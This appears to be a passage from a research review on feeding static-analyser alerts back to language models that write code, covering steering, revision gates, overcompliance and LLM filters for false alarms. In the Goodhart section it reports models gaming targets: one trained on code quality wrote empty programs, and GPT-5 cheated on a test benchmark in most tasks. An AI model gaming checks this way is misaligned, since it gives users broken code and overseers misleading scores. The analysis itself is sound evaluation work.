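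The gains from Steering, FDSP and Self-Refine are statistically significant. Steering uses by far the fewest extra tokens of the three, about 310 per program, but it is slow. Running Semgrep after every line and restarting the model raised DeepSeek's normal time per program from two seconds to about 19.

Self-Refine nearly matched Steering without any analyser, so a capable model can find many of these flaws if it reviews the code again. Steering's advantage is that it identifies the right line using a tenth of the tokens. GPT-5.2's recommendations may also explain part of Steering's success, since Comment, which passed on only Semgrep's message, left DeepSeek with fewer programs that both worked and were secure than before.

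The value of steering depends on whether someone tests the programs, because it turned many working but insecure programs into ones that didn't work. A team with good tests could discard the broken programs and retry those tasks, but a team without tests would have broken programs in place of insecure ones. Among the programs that worked, the insecure share fell from 45% to 22%, a much larger improvement than you would guess from the 12-point rise in the main measure.

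Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any method on any benchmark. Steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-72B's RiskyPy programs that the judge rated secure from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%. The share that were both secure and working fell from 34.7% to 30.6%. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern.

PromSec did worst, leaving only 1.4% of the smaller Qwen model's RiskyPy programs working. Lunghi and colleagues had to train its neural network themselves because its developers had not released a trained one, which may have put PromSec at a disadvantage. But Kadam cites a similar result from an earlier test by Dai and colleagues, where PromSec reduced the share of GPT-3.5's programs that were both secure and working from 32% to 24%.

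### Local fixes and rewrites

Semgrep had 225 rules available, but only 11 of them ever interrupted Steering, and just six did so ten or more times for any one model. Lunghi and colleagues compared each interrupted program with the unguided program for the same task. An interruption counted as solved if an insecure program became secure and still worked, and as broken if a working program stopped working. The table gives the solved share minus the broken share, in percentage points:

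| What the rule flags | DeepSeek | Qwen 72B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard XML parser | +28 | +3 | −6 |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | +64 | −33 | −32 |
| `pickle`, which can run code when it loads a file | +42 | −21 | −50 |
| Commands passed to the shell | −2 | −4 | −28 |
| Server open to all addresses | −23 | −16 | −26 |

The XML alert is easy to act on. The `defusedxml` library offers a safer parser with the same functions, so the model usually has to change only one line:

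```python
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET
```

This is the only rule with a positive score for more than one model. DeepSeek solved 30 of its 99 interruptions and broke two. Qwen2.5-72B solved nine and broke six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An alert on `eval` can require much more work. Here is the shortest way to write a calculator in Python:

```python
def calculate(expression):
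    return eval(expression)
```

`eval` is dangerous because it runs whatever a user types, including a command that deletes files. To replace it, the model has to write code that reads numbers, brackets and operators and applies the operators in the right order. DeepSeek solved 21 of its 33 cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved two of 63 and broke 23. Qwen could follow the instruction to remove `eval`, but it often could not write the replacement.

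Selecting rules by severity, as a team would when setting a gate, would not have picked out the useful ones here. Semgrep gives its higher severity, "error", to both the XML rule and the shell rule, yet the shell rule has a negative score for all three models. The `eval` rule, which helped DeepSeek most, is only a "warning", and so is the rule about open servers that did so much damage.

### A server nobody can reach

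The server that has to accept connections on all network addresses, the earlier example of a task-bound false alarm, comes from BaxBench. The benchmark runs each server in a container, a sealed-off environment on the test machine, and the tests connect from outside. The required address is 0.0.0.0:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")    # required by the task, flagged by Semgrep
app.run(host="127.0.0.1")  # no alert, but unreachable from outside
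```

Semgrep's rule is meant to catch servers that developers expose to the internet by accident. BaxBench deliberately requires an address that exposes the server, and Steering's prompt told the models to put the task first when an alert conflicted with it. But the models removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the unguided program had worked, and two of the three models removed it every time.

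Steering reduced the share of DeepSeek's servers that an exploit could break into from 32.1% to 22.2%, largely because the exploits could no longer connect to them. The share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that was both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. FDSP also rewrote the address, and only 2.4% of DeepSeek's servers still worked. No exploit succeeded against any of the servers after FDSP, so counting only successful attacks would make them look perfectly secure.

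The scores by rule understate this damage. Lunghi and colleagues say an interruption "did nothing" if the unguided program was already secure, even if the guided one no longer worked. DeepSeek lost about 45 working servers over three runs, but the counts by rule attribute only 18 broken servers to the address rule. The same definition makes the other rules, including the one for XML, look better than they are.

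Lunghi and colleagues call this behaviour overcompliance. But DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 39 of 73 cases under another rule, which flags programs that fetch a web address chosen while the program is running. Many RiskyPy tasks call for this. Perhaps the models complied less often with this rule because doing so is harder. A model can change a server's address by editing a few characters, but removing the fetch from a program meant only to fetch the user's page would remove most of what the program does.

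A developer who distrusts an alert usually ignores it, leaving the code unchanged. A model that receives the same alert can break the program by trying to fix a false alarm. The harm from a false alarm is therefore limited to an extra attempt only if that attempt is as good as the last. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that alerts which contradict the task should never reach the model. In this case, a team could prevent that by switching off one rule. The researchers also suggest requiring the model either to fix a problem or to justify the flagged code from the specification, but they did not test this.

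### Why the guiding analyser cannot be the judge

Many researchers measure a feedback loop by counting the alerts that remain at the end. Lunghi and colleagues scored the same RiskyPy programs in two ways to see how far this count can mislead. Four of their methods (Comment, Steering and both versions of FDSP) use an analyser's message to guide the model, which gives 12 comparisons across the three models. The share of programs that worked and drew no alert from Semgrep or Bandit rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and that the independent judge considered secure rose significantly in only two, Steering and FDSP with DeepSeek.

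With 73 tasks, a modest gain could easily fail to reach significance, but the independent score fell in seven of the 12 comparisons. For example, FDSP raised Qwen2.5-72B's share of working programs without alerts from 19% to 47%, while the model's share of secure working programs fell from 35% to 31%.

False alarms explain much of the gap. When a model clears a false alarm, the alert count falls but the program is no safer. Of DeepSeek's 115 secure working programs, 99 had started with an alert, so many alerts could be cleared without improving security. In about one in ten of the interruptions on RiskyPy, the alert went away but the program remained insecure, sometimes perhaps because of a different flaw. Scoring the programs with a second analyser gives limited protection against these problems, because Semgrep and Bandit have rules for many of the same constructs.

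Kadam describes CORE, a tool that uses language models to repair code that CodeQL has flagged. Human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks.

### The earlier, more favourable studies

Several earlier studies made feedback loops look far more effective. In *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, FDSP reduced the share of GPT-4's programs that Bandit flagged from 40.2% to 7.4%, but Bandit had also supplied the feedback. The share that CodeQL flagged fell from 17.9% to 7.7%, about a third as many percentage points. That is still a drop of more than half, so the loop did more than hide problems from Bandit. Nobody checked whether the repaired programs worked, and on BaxBench FDSP broke nearly all the programs.

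In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks and marked a few alerts from Bandit and Pylint, a checker for style and errors, at the relevant lines of each program. The model then revised the program, for up to ten rounds. The share of programs with a Bandit alert fell from about 45% to 13%. The loop never replaced a program that passed its tests with one that failed them, and the share that passed rose by about ten percentage points, to 47%.

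This is better evidence than a loop without tests would provide, but the security figure is still Bandit's own count, and the tests protected fewer programs than they seem to. If both the old and new versions failed the tests, the loop kept the one with fewer or less serious alerts. Only about 37% of the programs passed at the start, so for most tasks the loop could at first accept a revision that cleared alerts in any way, even if the program still failed the tests.

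One of Blyth and colleagues' own examples shows what can go wrong. The task is to count the rows in a database table that the user names:

```python
cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")     # flagged
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))  # no alert
```

The paper presents the second version as a successful fix. That version uses a placeholder, the standard remedy for SQL injection, but SQL allows placeholders only for values, not for table names. The database rejects the query every time, and the function prints an error and returns nothing. Checking the name against a list of permitted tables would have been safe and would have worked.

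The Venice study has a similar weakness. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) asked four older open models to write C programs for 100 simple tasks and checked the programs with Infer, Facebook's analyser. Between 87% and 96% of the programs drew no safety alert. When given Infer's reports on the remaining programs, the models repaired up to 89% of the reported vulnerabilities, but they repaired only 59% of the programs that had failed their tests.

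Infer both found the vulnerabilities and decided whether they were gone. Kadam reports that the best model cleared 39 of 44 alerts (89%). It also reports that the researchers knew some of the alerts were false, and that the models "fixed" those too. Nobody tested afterwards whether the programs still worked. The 89% is good evidence that even fairly weak models working in C can make an alert go away, but much weaker evidence of how many programs became safer. The false alarms that the models "fixed" look like an early sign of overcompliance.

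### Feedback against extra drafts

A loop also calls the model several times, so a fair comparison would give the alternative the same number of calls. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving generated code, 124 of them on feedback from tools, and found that few made such a comparison. The number of alerts from the tool that supplied the feedback reliably fell. Researchers often did not check whether the programs still worked. When they did, correctness held up mainly in loops that rejected any revision that failed its tests.

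Kadam then ran the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models. In one condition, an analyser loop returned up to three alerts per round and kept a revision only if it passed the public tests and had fewer alerts. In the other, the model wrote four separate drafts without seeing any alerts, and the software kept the one with the best alert score among those that passed the tests. Both used at most four calls. These are averages over the four models:

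| Method | Programs with a security alert | Secure and working on CWEval | Secure and working on BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 45% | 54% | 37% |
| Best of four drafts | 36% | 58% | 43% |
| Analyser loop | 15% | 60% | 42% |

The loop does far better than choosing from four drafts when measured by alert count. It does about as well on the tests and exploits of the other two benchmarks, where the small differences are within the margin of error. Alerts were useful in both conditions, since the software also used them to pick the best draft, but showing them to the model brought no detectable further improvement on those tests and exploits.

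The loop did at least improve on a single draft for all four models on both benchmarks, a better record than guidance had in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment. The models were mostly stronger, but the tests probably helped too. Rejecting revisions that fail a test gives the loop some protection against alerts that contradict the task, which FDSP lacked. Public tests cover only some of what a program should do, so this protection is incomplete. On HumanEval+, an older set of programming problems, the loop's programs passed the full tests up to ten percentage points less often than single drafts did. Kadam found no such loss on contest problems published after the models' training, so the fall may be due more to that benchmark than to the loop.

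Kadam also tested 29 published methods for making generated code more secure, all with the same Gemma model. Compared with choosing the best of several drafts, 23 reduced the alerts from Meta's Insecure Code Detector, but only six raised the share of programs that were both secure and working on CWEval. Many of the individual differences are too small to be certain of, but the contrast between 23 and six closely resembles what Lunghi and colleagues found when they scored their own programs in two ways.

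### Python, single files and no agents

Lunghi and colleagues tested only single-file Python tasks, using two analysers with standard rules. CodeQL was too slow to run after every line, and an analyser that follows data more closely might have sent the models fewer false alarms. They also did not test a plain request for secure code in the prompt, so it is unclear how much of Steering's benefit that could have achieved.

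The two Qwen models differ from DeepSeek's in age, size and developer, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference in results. Size alone seems unlikely to explain it, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did little better with guidance than the 14-billion-parameter one.

The models also did not work as agents, which can run their own code and look at the result. Running the code might prevent many of the failures with `eval`, because a quick trial would show that the calculator no longer works. It might not help with the server, because an agent that started its server on 127.0.0.1 and tested it from the same machine would get a normal reply. The fault would appear only when somebody tried to connect from another machine.

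## Many rounds of revision behind a scanner

The loops described so far stop once a program passes, but most software keeps changing. A developer may ask a model for a new feature, then faster code, then a tidier version, and the model builds each version on the last. A static analyser, or scanner, can check every version and reject any that brings a new alert. But if it misses a flaw in one round, later versions inherit it unless another change happens to remove it.

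Rare misses therefore add up. If each round has a 2% chance of adding a flaw that the analyser can't detect, about 18% of programs (1 − 0.98¹⁰) will contain at least one after ten rounds, and about 64% after 50.

### Ten rounds with Semgrep as the gate

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) started with 24 short Python and Java programs for tasks such as logins, database queries and file path handling. Each program began with its defences in place and a set of tests. A model revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request: add features, improve performance, strengthen security, or make some vaguer improvement. This produced 96 chains of revisions per model. With GPT-4o and no gate, 43.7% of the chains ended with more Semgrep alerts than they started with.

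The team then compared several gates using GPT-5-Nano, a small model, and counted only severe alerts. Claude Opus 4.5 also reviewed the first and last version in each chain for security problems that Semgrep's rules might not cover, such as a missing safety check. The reviewer had no say in which versions the gate accepted. These are the shares of chains that got worse on each measure:

| Gate | More severe alerts from Semgrep | More problems found by the reviewer | Lines changed |
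|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The zeros follow from the rule that rejects any version with a new alert. The 20.8% is surprising because it suggests that the Semgrep gate made hidden decline more common.

### Whether the gate did harm

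The difference could easily be due to chance. The Semgrep percentages are consistent with 96 chains (11.5% is 11 of them), so the reviewer would have found a decline in 20 chains with the gate and 12 without. If the gate had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 18% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

The reviewer may also have read only half of the chains. The reviewer's percentages for all seven methods that Chen and colleagues compared fit either 48 or 96 chains. With 96, all seven counts would have to be even, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. With 48, the comparison is ten against six, and the chance of such a gap rises to about 40%.

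Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a passed scan as a sign that the code is safe enough, and so attempts larger rewrites. Their table gives this hypothesis little support, since the model changed almost the same number of lines with the Semgrep gate as without it. When Semgrep was added to a gate that already ran tests, the rate of hidden decline was 12.5% instead of 22.9%, although that difference could also be due to chance.

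Kadam repeats the rise from 12.5% to 20.8% without mentioning this uncertainty. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the gate removed all the decline Semgrep could detect. There is no sign that it reduced the rest.

### The deleted validation function

In one chain, the user asked the model to simplify a program that protects a database against SQL injection. The model removed a function called `validate_user_input`. The relevant code might have looked like this:

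```python
validate_user_input(name)     # the model deleted this check
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Neither Semgrep nor CodeQL raised an alert, because a deletion leaves no construct for a rule to match. The remaining line is safe against SQL injection because it uses a placeholder. The program lost a second layer of defence, which might matter if another part of the program later showed the name on a web page. The 20.8% is therefore not the share of programs an attacker could break into.

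In a second case, the user asked for better performance, and the model replaced specific error handling with an empty `except` block, so errors would pass unnoticed. Chen and colleagues say that no known rule matches this change, but Bandit has one for this construct. A gate that used Bandit would have caught the change if it blocked on low-severity alerts.

The third case is less clearly a mistake by the model. The user asked for "an administrator shortcut", and the model wrote one that skipped the permission checks. A gate that stops this code may protect the user or may block what they wanted.

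The team confirmed these three cases by hand. The totals depend on the Opus reviewer, which could have missed problems or reported harmless changes. Random errors probably don't explain most of the hidden decline, since they should also have affected the system that scored 2.1%.

### Protecting the defences

That system protects the parts of a program that keep it secure. Before each round, it searches the code for three kinds of element, which Chen and colleagues call anchors:

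- functions that guard something, which it recognises by names such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, or by their position between a user's input and a dangerous operation;
- defensive patterns, such as a line that raises a permission error or a query with placeholders;
- rules for the type of task, for example that all file paths must be normalised.

A new version has to pass the tests, add no new severe alerts, change no more than a set number of lines, and keep the important anchors. If it fails, the system records the reason as a lesson, such as "avoid deleting functions whose names contain validate", and the model tries again. If the retries run out, the system keeps the old version. The model can also request to move an anchor, because renaming a function could otherwise trigger a false alarm.

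This strictness reduces the number of tasks completed. Without any gate, the model completed every task. With the gate but no anchors, the system rejected 42% of versions and completed 72% of tasks. Adding anchors raised rejections to 52% and lowered completion to 66%. The recorded lessons more than reversed both changes, cutting rejections to 39% and raising completion to 77%, because the share of successful repairs after a rejection rose from 23% to 53%.

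Nearly a quarter of the tasks still went unfinished. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected versions were harmless, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

The drop from 20.8% to 2.1% is too large to put down to chance, even with 48 chains, but it is harder to say how much of it the anchors caused. The fairest comparison is with the gate that used both tests and Semgrep, at 12.5%. A gap as large as that between 12.5% and 2.1% would arise by chance about 1% of the time with 96 chains and 11% with 48. The full system also differs from that gate in its lessons and its limit on changes, and the team didn't measure hidden decline with each part removed. The reviewer looked for much the same things that the anchors protect, such as missing defensive logic, so a reviewer with other priorities might have found more decline.

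### What revision does without a gate

Code can become less secure over many rounds of revision when no analyser screens the changes. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten secure C and Java programs ten times each under four kinds of request, producing 400 versions. They checked the versions for vulnerabilities with several analysers and by hand, but did not reject any of them.

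The paper's headline result is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The baseline for that percentage is unclear, because the original programs had no known vulnerabilities and the paper gives no count of critical ones by round. The totals are easier to interpret. The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the earliest rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three.

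Some of the decline involved deletions like the one in Chen and colleagues' example. When asked for more speed, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round. A gate might have missed such deletions but stopped other changes that were easier to catch. In a database program, the model dropped the placeholders in round two and was joining text into queries by round four, which is the standard example of what a taint rule detects.

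Requests for new features did the most harm in both experiments, and requests for better security did the least. In Shukla and colleagues' study, feature requests accounted for 158 of the 387 vulnerabilities and security requests for 38. This may be partly because new features add code, which creates more places for flaws. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation (2025)* also found that models wrote correct and secure code 20–27% less often when a task was spread over several requests, and that longer prompts alone did not explain the drop.

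Both revision experiments started from secure code, so there was far more room for it to get worse than to improve. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) started from flawed cloud configuration code and got a more favourable result. They examined files for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers, storage and networks from a written description. Checkov, a static analyser for such files, ran a list of security checks, and the loop sent any failures back to Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large for up to five rounds. The loop had no rule for rejecting a worse version.

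The average share of checks passed rose from 73% to about 83%. However, in 13.8% of 5,968 sequences, at least one check that had passed in one version failed in the next. A stricter count gives 3.3%. The counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a file. If a revision leaves one of a file's two encrypted storage areas unencrypted, the first count includes this as a loss but the stricter one does not, because the check still passes for the other area.

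The strict count therefore misses some real losses. The broad count records a loss even when a file has one encrypted and one unencrypted area in both versions and nothing has changed, so the true figure probably lies between the two. Many sequences also had no two consecutive versions that Checkov could compare. Among the revisions it could compare, 24.8% lost a check by the broad count and 5.2% by the strict one.

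Most losses came from rewriting too much. In 79% of the revisions that lost a check on the broad count, the model had added, removed or reorganised whole blocks. These revisions changed 140 lines on average, against 54 for the others. About 37% of the lost checks passed again later, often in the very next round, so a gate that rejected every revision with a lost check would also have blocked some useful work in progress. The pass rate barely improved after round three, and Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping there. They also suggest locking the checks that already pass, which is similar to using anchors, but did not test it.

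Checkov supplied both the feedback and the score, so this experiment didn't measure security problems that Checkov doesn't check for. The models are also almost two years old, and newer ones may make smaller edits.

### Clean scans from code that doesn't work

A model can also clear an analyser's warnings by breaking the program. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for making generated code safer. SVEN steers the model with a learned prefix, and SafeCoder retrains it. PromSec, which did worst in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, revises the code until the analyser finds nothing or the process reaches a limit on rounds. They evaluated the results with CodeQL and with unit tests that checked both function and security.

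The first three columns below are shares of all the programs that each method should have produced. The last is worked out from them and gives the possible range:

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Working and secure according to tests | Not working | Share of CodeQL's "secure" programs that don't work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% | 50–69% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% | 44–57% |
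| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 59–61% |

The paper's abstract says 37–60% of the "secure" programs don't work, but those are percentages of all the programs. The correct share of secure-rated programs that don't work can only be given as a range, because the paper doesn't say how many of the broken programs CodeQL flagged. For SVEN, 46.0% of all programs were broken and CodeQL flagged 13.1%, so at least 32.9% were both broken and rated secure. That is at least about half of the 66.3% rated secure. The abstract's figure is about right for PromSec and too low for the other two.

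The security methods may not have caused all these failures. Tessa and colleagues did not test the underlying models without them, and those models are old and weak. Even the largest SVEN model solved only 17% of a standard set of programming problems on its first attempt. The figures still show that a clean CodeQL result can mean very little when nobody runs the code, since PromSec had by far the best rating but also the most broken programs.

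### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People count scanner alerts because insecure code often has more of them. But a revision loop that keeps only code with few alerts also keeps code that has few alerts for other reasons, perhaps because it does nothing.

PromSec is probably an instance, since it revises code specifically to remove alerts. Kadam describes a purer one, in which researchers rewarded a model in training for code quality alone and it learned to write empty programs or only comments. Kadam's own experiment includes a milder case. The analyser loop left 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability alerts per 1,000 lines than choosing the best of four drafts, but a language model that judged readability gave the loop's code lower marks for all four models tested. Human raters also scored it slightly lower, though the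 difference was within the margin of error.

The target can also be a poor choice from the start. Blyth and colleagues' loop gives each program a total of penalty points. Among programs that pass their tests, it accepts any revision whose total is no higher than before. A low-severity security alert adds 10 points and a style complaint adds 3, so a revision that clears four style complaints can be accepted even if it introduces a new low-severity security alert.

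Goodhart's law fits Chen and colleagues' Semgrep gate only partly. The gate made the alert count useless for comparing the finished programs, because no chain ended with more severe alerts than it started with, including the fifth that the reviewer judged to have got worse. The evidence that aiming at the count also made the code less secure could be chance. The law does not apply to the decline in Shukla and colleagues' experiment, where nothing in the loop rewarded a low count, or to the lost Checkov checks, where the models failed to hit the target.

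A model can also write code only to pass the tests in a gate. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to catch this, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. A team can keep some tests out of the revision loop and run them only on the finished program. If it then sends the failures back to the model, the model can write code to pass those tests too, and the team needs new ones.

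## Checking an alert a second time before acting on it

The revision loops described so far change the code after every alert, even though many alerts are false. A loop could instead check each alert first and rewrite the code only if the check confirms it, much as auto mode's second stage reviews whatever the first stage blocks. That would prevent unnecessary rewrites, including those that break working programs. But a second check can also dismiss a correct alert, leaving the flaw in the code.

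Dismissing an alert takes more evidence than confirming one. A checker can confirm a bug by finding one run of the program that triggers it, but to dismiss the alert it has to rule out every run that could.

### Proving that the fault cannot happen

This code, in outline from an Android sound driver, shows how easily a checker can go wrong:

```c
int items[16];
long count = control->value[0];     // 64-bit number chosen by the user
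if (count > 16) return -EINVAL;
int n = count;                      // keeps only the lowest 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = control->value[i];   // alert: may write past the end
```

The check doesn't keep the loop inside the array, because `count` may be negative and any negative number passes. When the program copies `count` into the smaller variable `n`, it drops the upper 32 bits, which turns −4,294,967,279 into 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, one position past the end. The bug is real and the vendor has patched it, but a model-based filter and human reviewers had both overlooked it.

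Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, found it again with EVIDENT, a system in which a model prepares the evidence but doesn't judge the alert. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the kernel's source code and writes a small C program, called a harness, which sets up the objects the driver needs and then calls the relevant driver code.
2. The harness must let every number that an attacker might control take any value its type allows.
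3. EVIDENT checks the harness for mistakes that could hide a bug and returns any it finds to the model for repair.
4. Frama-C/Eva, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, tries to prove that the reported fault can't happen in the harness.

EVIDENT removes the alert only if the harness passes its checks and the proof succeeds.

The weakness is that Eva analyses the harness, not the driver itself. If the model had limited `count` to between 0 and 16, a sensible guess about normal use, Eva would have correctly proved the harness safe and missed the bug. The models did make such mistakes. In one harness, the model let an array index take any value but added its own bounds check before calling the driver. In another, it left a function pointer empty, so the program skipped part of the code that the alert was about.

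### The price of a missed bug

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 alerts from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with two filters in which the model makes the final decision. One was BugLens, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. The other was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the whole kernel source. They also ran Codex with extra instructions to avoid dismissing real bugs.

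| Model | Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Bugs lost (of 40) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | |
| | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 1.8 |
| | Codex | 124 | 18 | 1.2 |
| | Codex, cautious | 123 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | |
| | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | |
| | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | |
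| | BugLens | 28 | 4 | none |

The break-even figure is the number of false alarms that one missed bug must count for before EVIDENT becomes the better choice. With GPT-5.5, BugLens removed 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT but lost 14 bugs, so the break-even figure is 25 / 14, or about 1.8. With GPT-5.4 mini there is no break-even point, because EVIDENT removed more false alarms and lost fewer bugs.

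If a false alarm costs $25 to dismiss, as in the earlier example, EVIDENT is the better choice in every comparison once a missed bug costs more than about $56. Very few kernel memory bugs cost less than that. EVIDENT has lower overall accuracy than BugLens with GPT-5.5 (71% versus 76.5%), but accuracy treats a missed bug and a false alarm as equally bad. If they did cost the same, BugLens would be the better choice, even though it is the less careful filter.

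The filters that let the model decide also have to do better than no filter. BugLens with GPT-5.5 removed about nine false alarms for each bug it lost, and the cautious version of Codex removed about 11, the best ratio of the six filters. If missing a bug costs more than reading 11 false alarms, or about $280, a team would do better to read all 200 alerts than to use any of these filters.

EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs, but with so small a sample its true miss rate could be as high as 9% (the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval). At that rate it would miss three or four bugs in 40, and the highest break-even figure would rise from 2.2 to about 2.8, which hardly changes the conclusion. A more serious concern is that 39 of the 40 bugs came from one detector and two groups of drivers. Li and colleagues also debugged their harness checks on the same 200 alerts, although with a different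 model. EVIDENT may well miss bugs in other kinds of code.

They then relaxed EVIDENT's rules one at a time, using GPT-5.5. When the model could choose the input values and nothing checked the harness, the system removed 116 false alarms but lost nine bugs. When inputs had to cover their full range but the harness went unchecked, it removed 99 and lost one. Finally, they gave GPT-5.5 the finished harnesses and Eva's results and let it decide which alarms were false. It removed 98 false alarms, four fewer than EVIDENT, and lost four bugs. In three of those four cases, it had misunderstood C's integer rules, which also make the sound driver's bug hard to see.

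With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT takes about ten minutes and costs about 50 cents per alert, or roughly a dollar for each false alarm it removes. It leaves 98 of the 200 alerts for someone to read, 58 of them false. The most common reasons were that Eva wasn't precise enough to complete the proof (22 cases) and that the harness replaced other functions with simplified stand-ins that left out some of their safety checks (21 cases).

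### Filters in which a model decides

Most published filters leave the decision to a model. Xiong and Zhang gave alerts to three agents that can open and search a project's files, and ran each agent on three models. The best combination was SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. On the OWASP Benchmark, it cut the share of safe programs flagged by at least one analyser from 98.3% to 6.3%. In case 00105, for instance, it ran the calculation in Python and found that the condition is always true.

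The same agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. It dismissed 1% of the SQL injections and 2% of the command injections, but 77% of the weak cryptography cases and 84% of the weak hashing cases. Four types of weakness account for about 290 of the 314, and the agent dismissed about 2% of the vulnerabilities of the other seven types. It could follow data through a program reliably, but it tended to classify outdated algorithms as poor practice rather than as vulnerabilities. A team could let such an agent dismiss injection alerts and fix the hashing ones without a second check, since the fix usually means changing one line.

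ZeroFalse, a filter by Iranmanesh and colleagues, gives the model more guidance. With each CodeQL alert, it supplies the path the data takes and 10 to 20 rules about that type of weakness, such as which operations people often mistake for sanitizers. On the OWASP alerts, ZeroFalse with Grok 4 removed about 85% of the false alarms and dismissed less than 1% of the real vulnerabilities. The rules may be why it dismissed so many fewer real vulnerabilities than Xiong and Zhang's agent, but the models and the sets of alerts also differed.

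The next table shows results from real projects, worked out from the published percentages where necessary:

| Filter and model | False alarms removed | Real faults dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 (Java) | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek Chat (Java) | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 (C and C++) | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |
| ZeroFalse with GPT-5 (Java) | 32 of 35 | 0 of 23 |
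| ZeroFalse with gpt-oss-20b (Java) | 33 of 35 | 5 of 23 |

Xiong and Zhang's paper reports that agents can identify up to 93.3% of false alarms in real Java projects, a headline figure that comes from the first row. The agent that achieved this dismissed most of the alerts it checked, including two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities.

The third row looks excellent, and the model can't have memorised the answers, because the bug fixes in those projects came after its training. Exploring the code clearly helped. Without an agent, the same model recognised only eight of the 22 false alarms, even when it received exactly the files the agent had read. However, at least 12 of the 22 concerned variables that the program supposedly never used, and a search for the variable's name settles whether it is used. Those 12 are little evidence of how well the agent handles harder alerts.

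ZeroFalse's results on real projects should also be read with caution. Two of the seven projects produced 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the alerts for real vulnerabilities. Dismissing every alert from those two projects and keeping all the others would have outscored eight of the ten models tested. Iranmanesh and colleagues also labelled alerts by comparing them with the fix for one known vulnerability in each project, so an alert about a different, unfixed flaw would count as false.

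*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) criticises how researchers score these filters. ZeroFalse's OWASP data has no false alarms for two of its ten types of weakness, so it can't be used to test whether the filter would recognise false alarms of those types. A filter can also get a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by keeping nearly every alert. On the same OWASP alerts, a filter that removed nothing would get an F1 score of 0.85 out of 1 for identifying real vulnerabilities.

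Some recent systems have lost few real defects on larger samples. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that collects the code that the flagged operation depends on before the model decides. It rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects, so it removed about 18 false alarms for each defect it lost. At Tencent, the best filter that Du and colleagues tested classified 93–94% of alerts correctly, though most of those alerts involved only short pieces of code.

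### Models check alarms but trust assurances

Besides warnings, an analyser's output can include assurances, such as a note that a bounds check protects a certain line. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat both kinds of message. They asked models to judge each function in 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one patched, with the help of an analyser's notes. They deliberately made some notes false, either by describing a missing check as present (a false assurance) or by describing a check added by the patch as missing (a false alarm).

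DeepSeek Chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In a follow-up test, four of the seven models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 11 model configurations, and they raised DeepSeek Chat's accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%. The model looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and concluded the function was safe.

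In its answers, DeepSeek Chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could refute most false assurances but often didn't check them unless asked.

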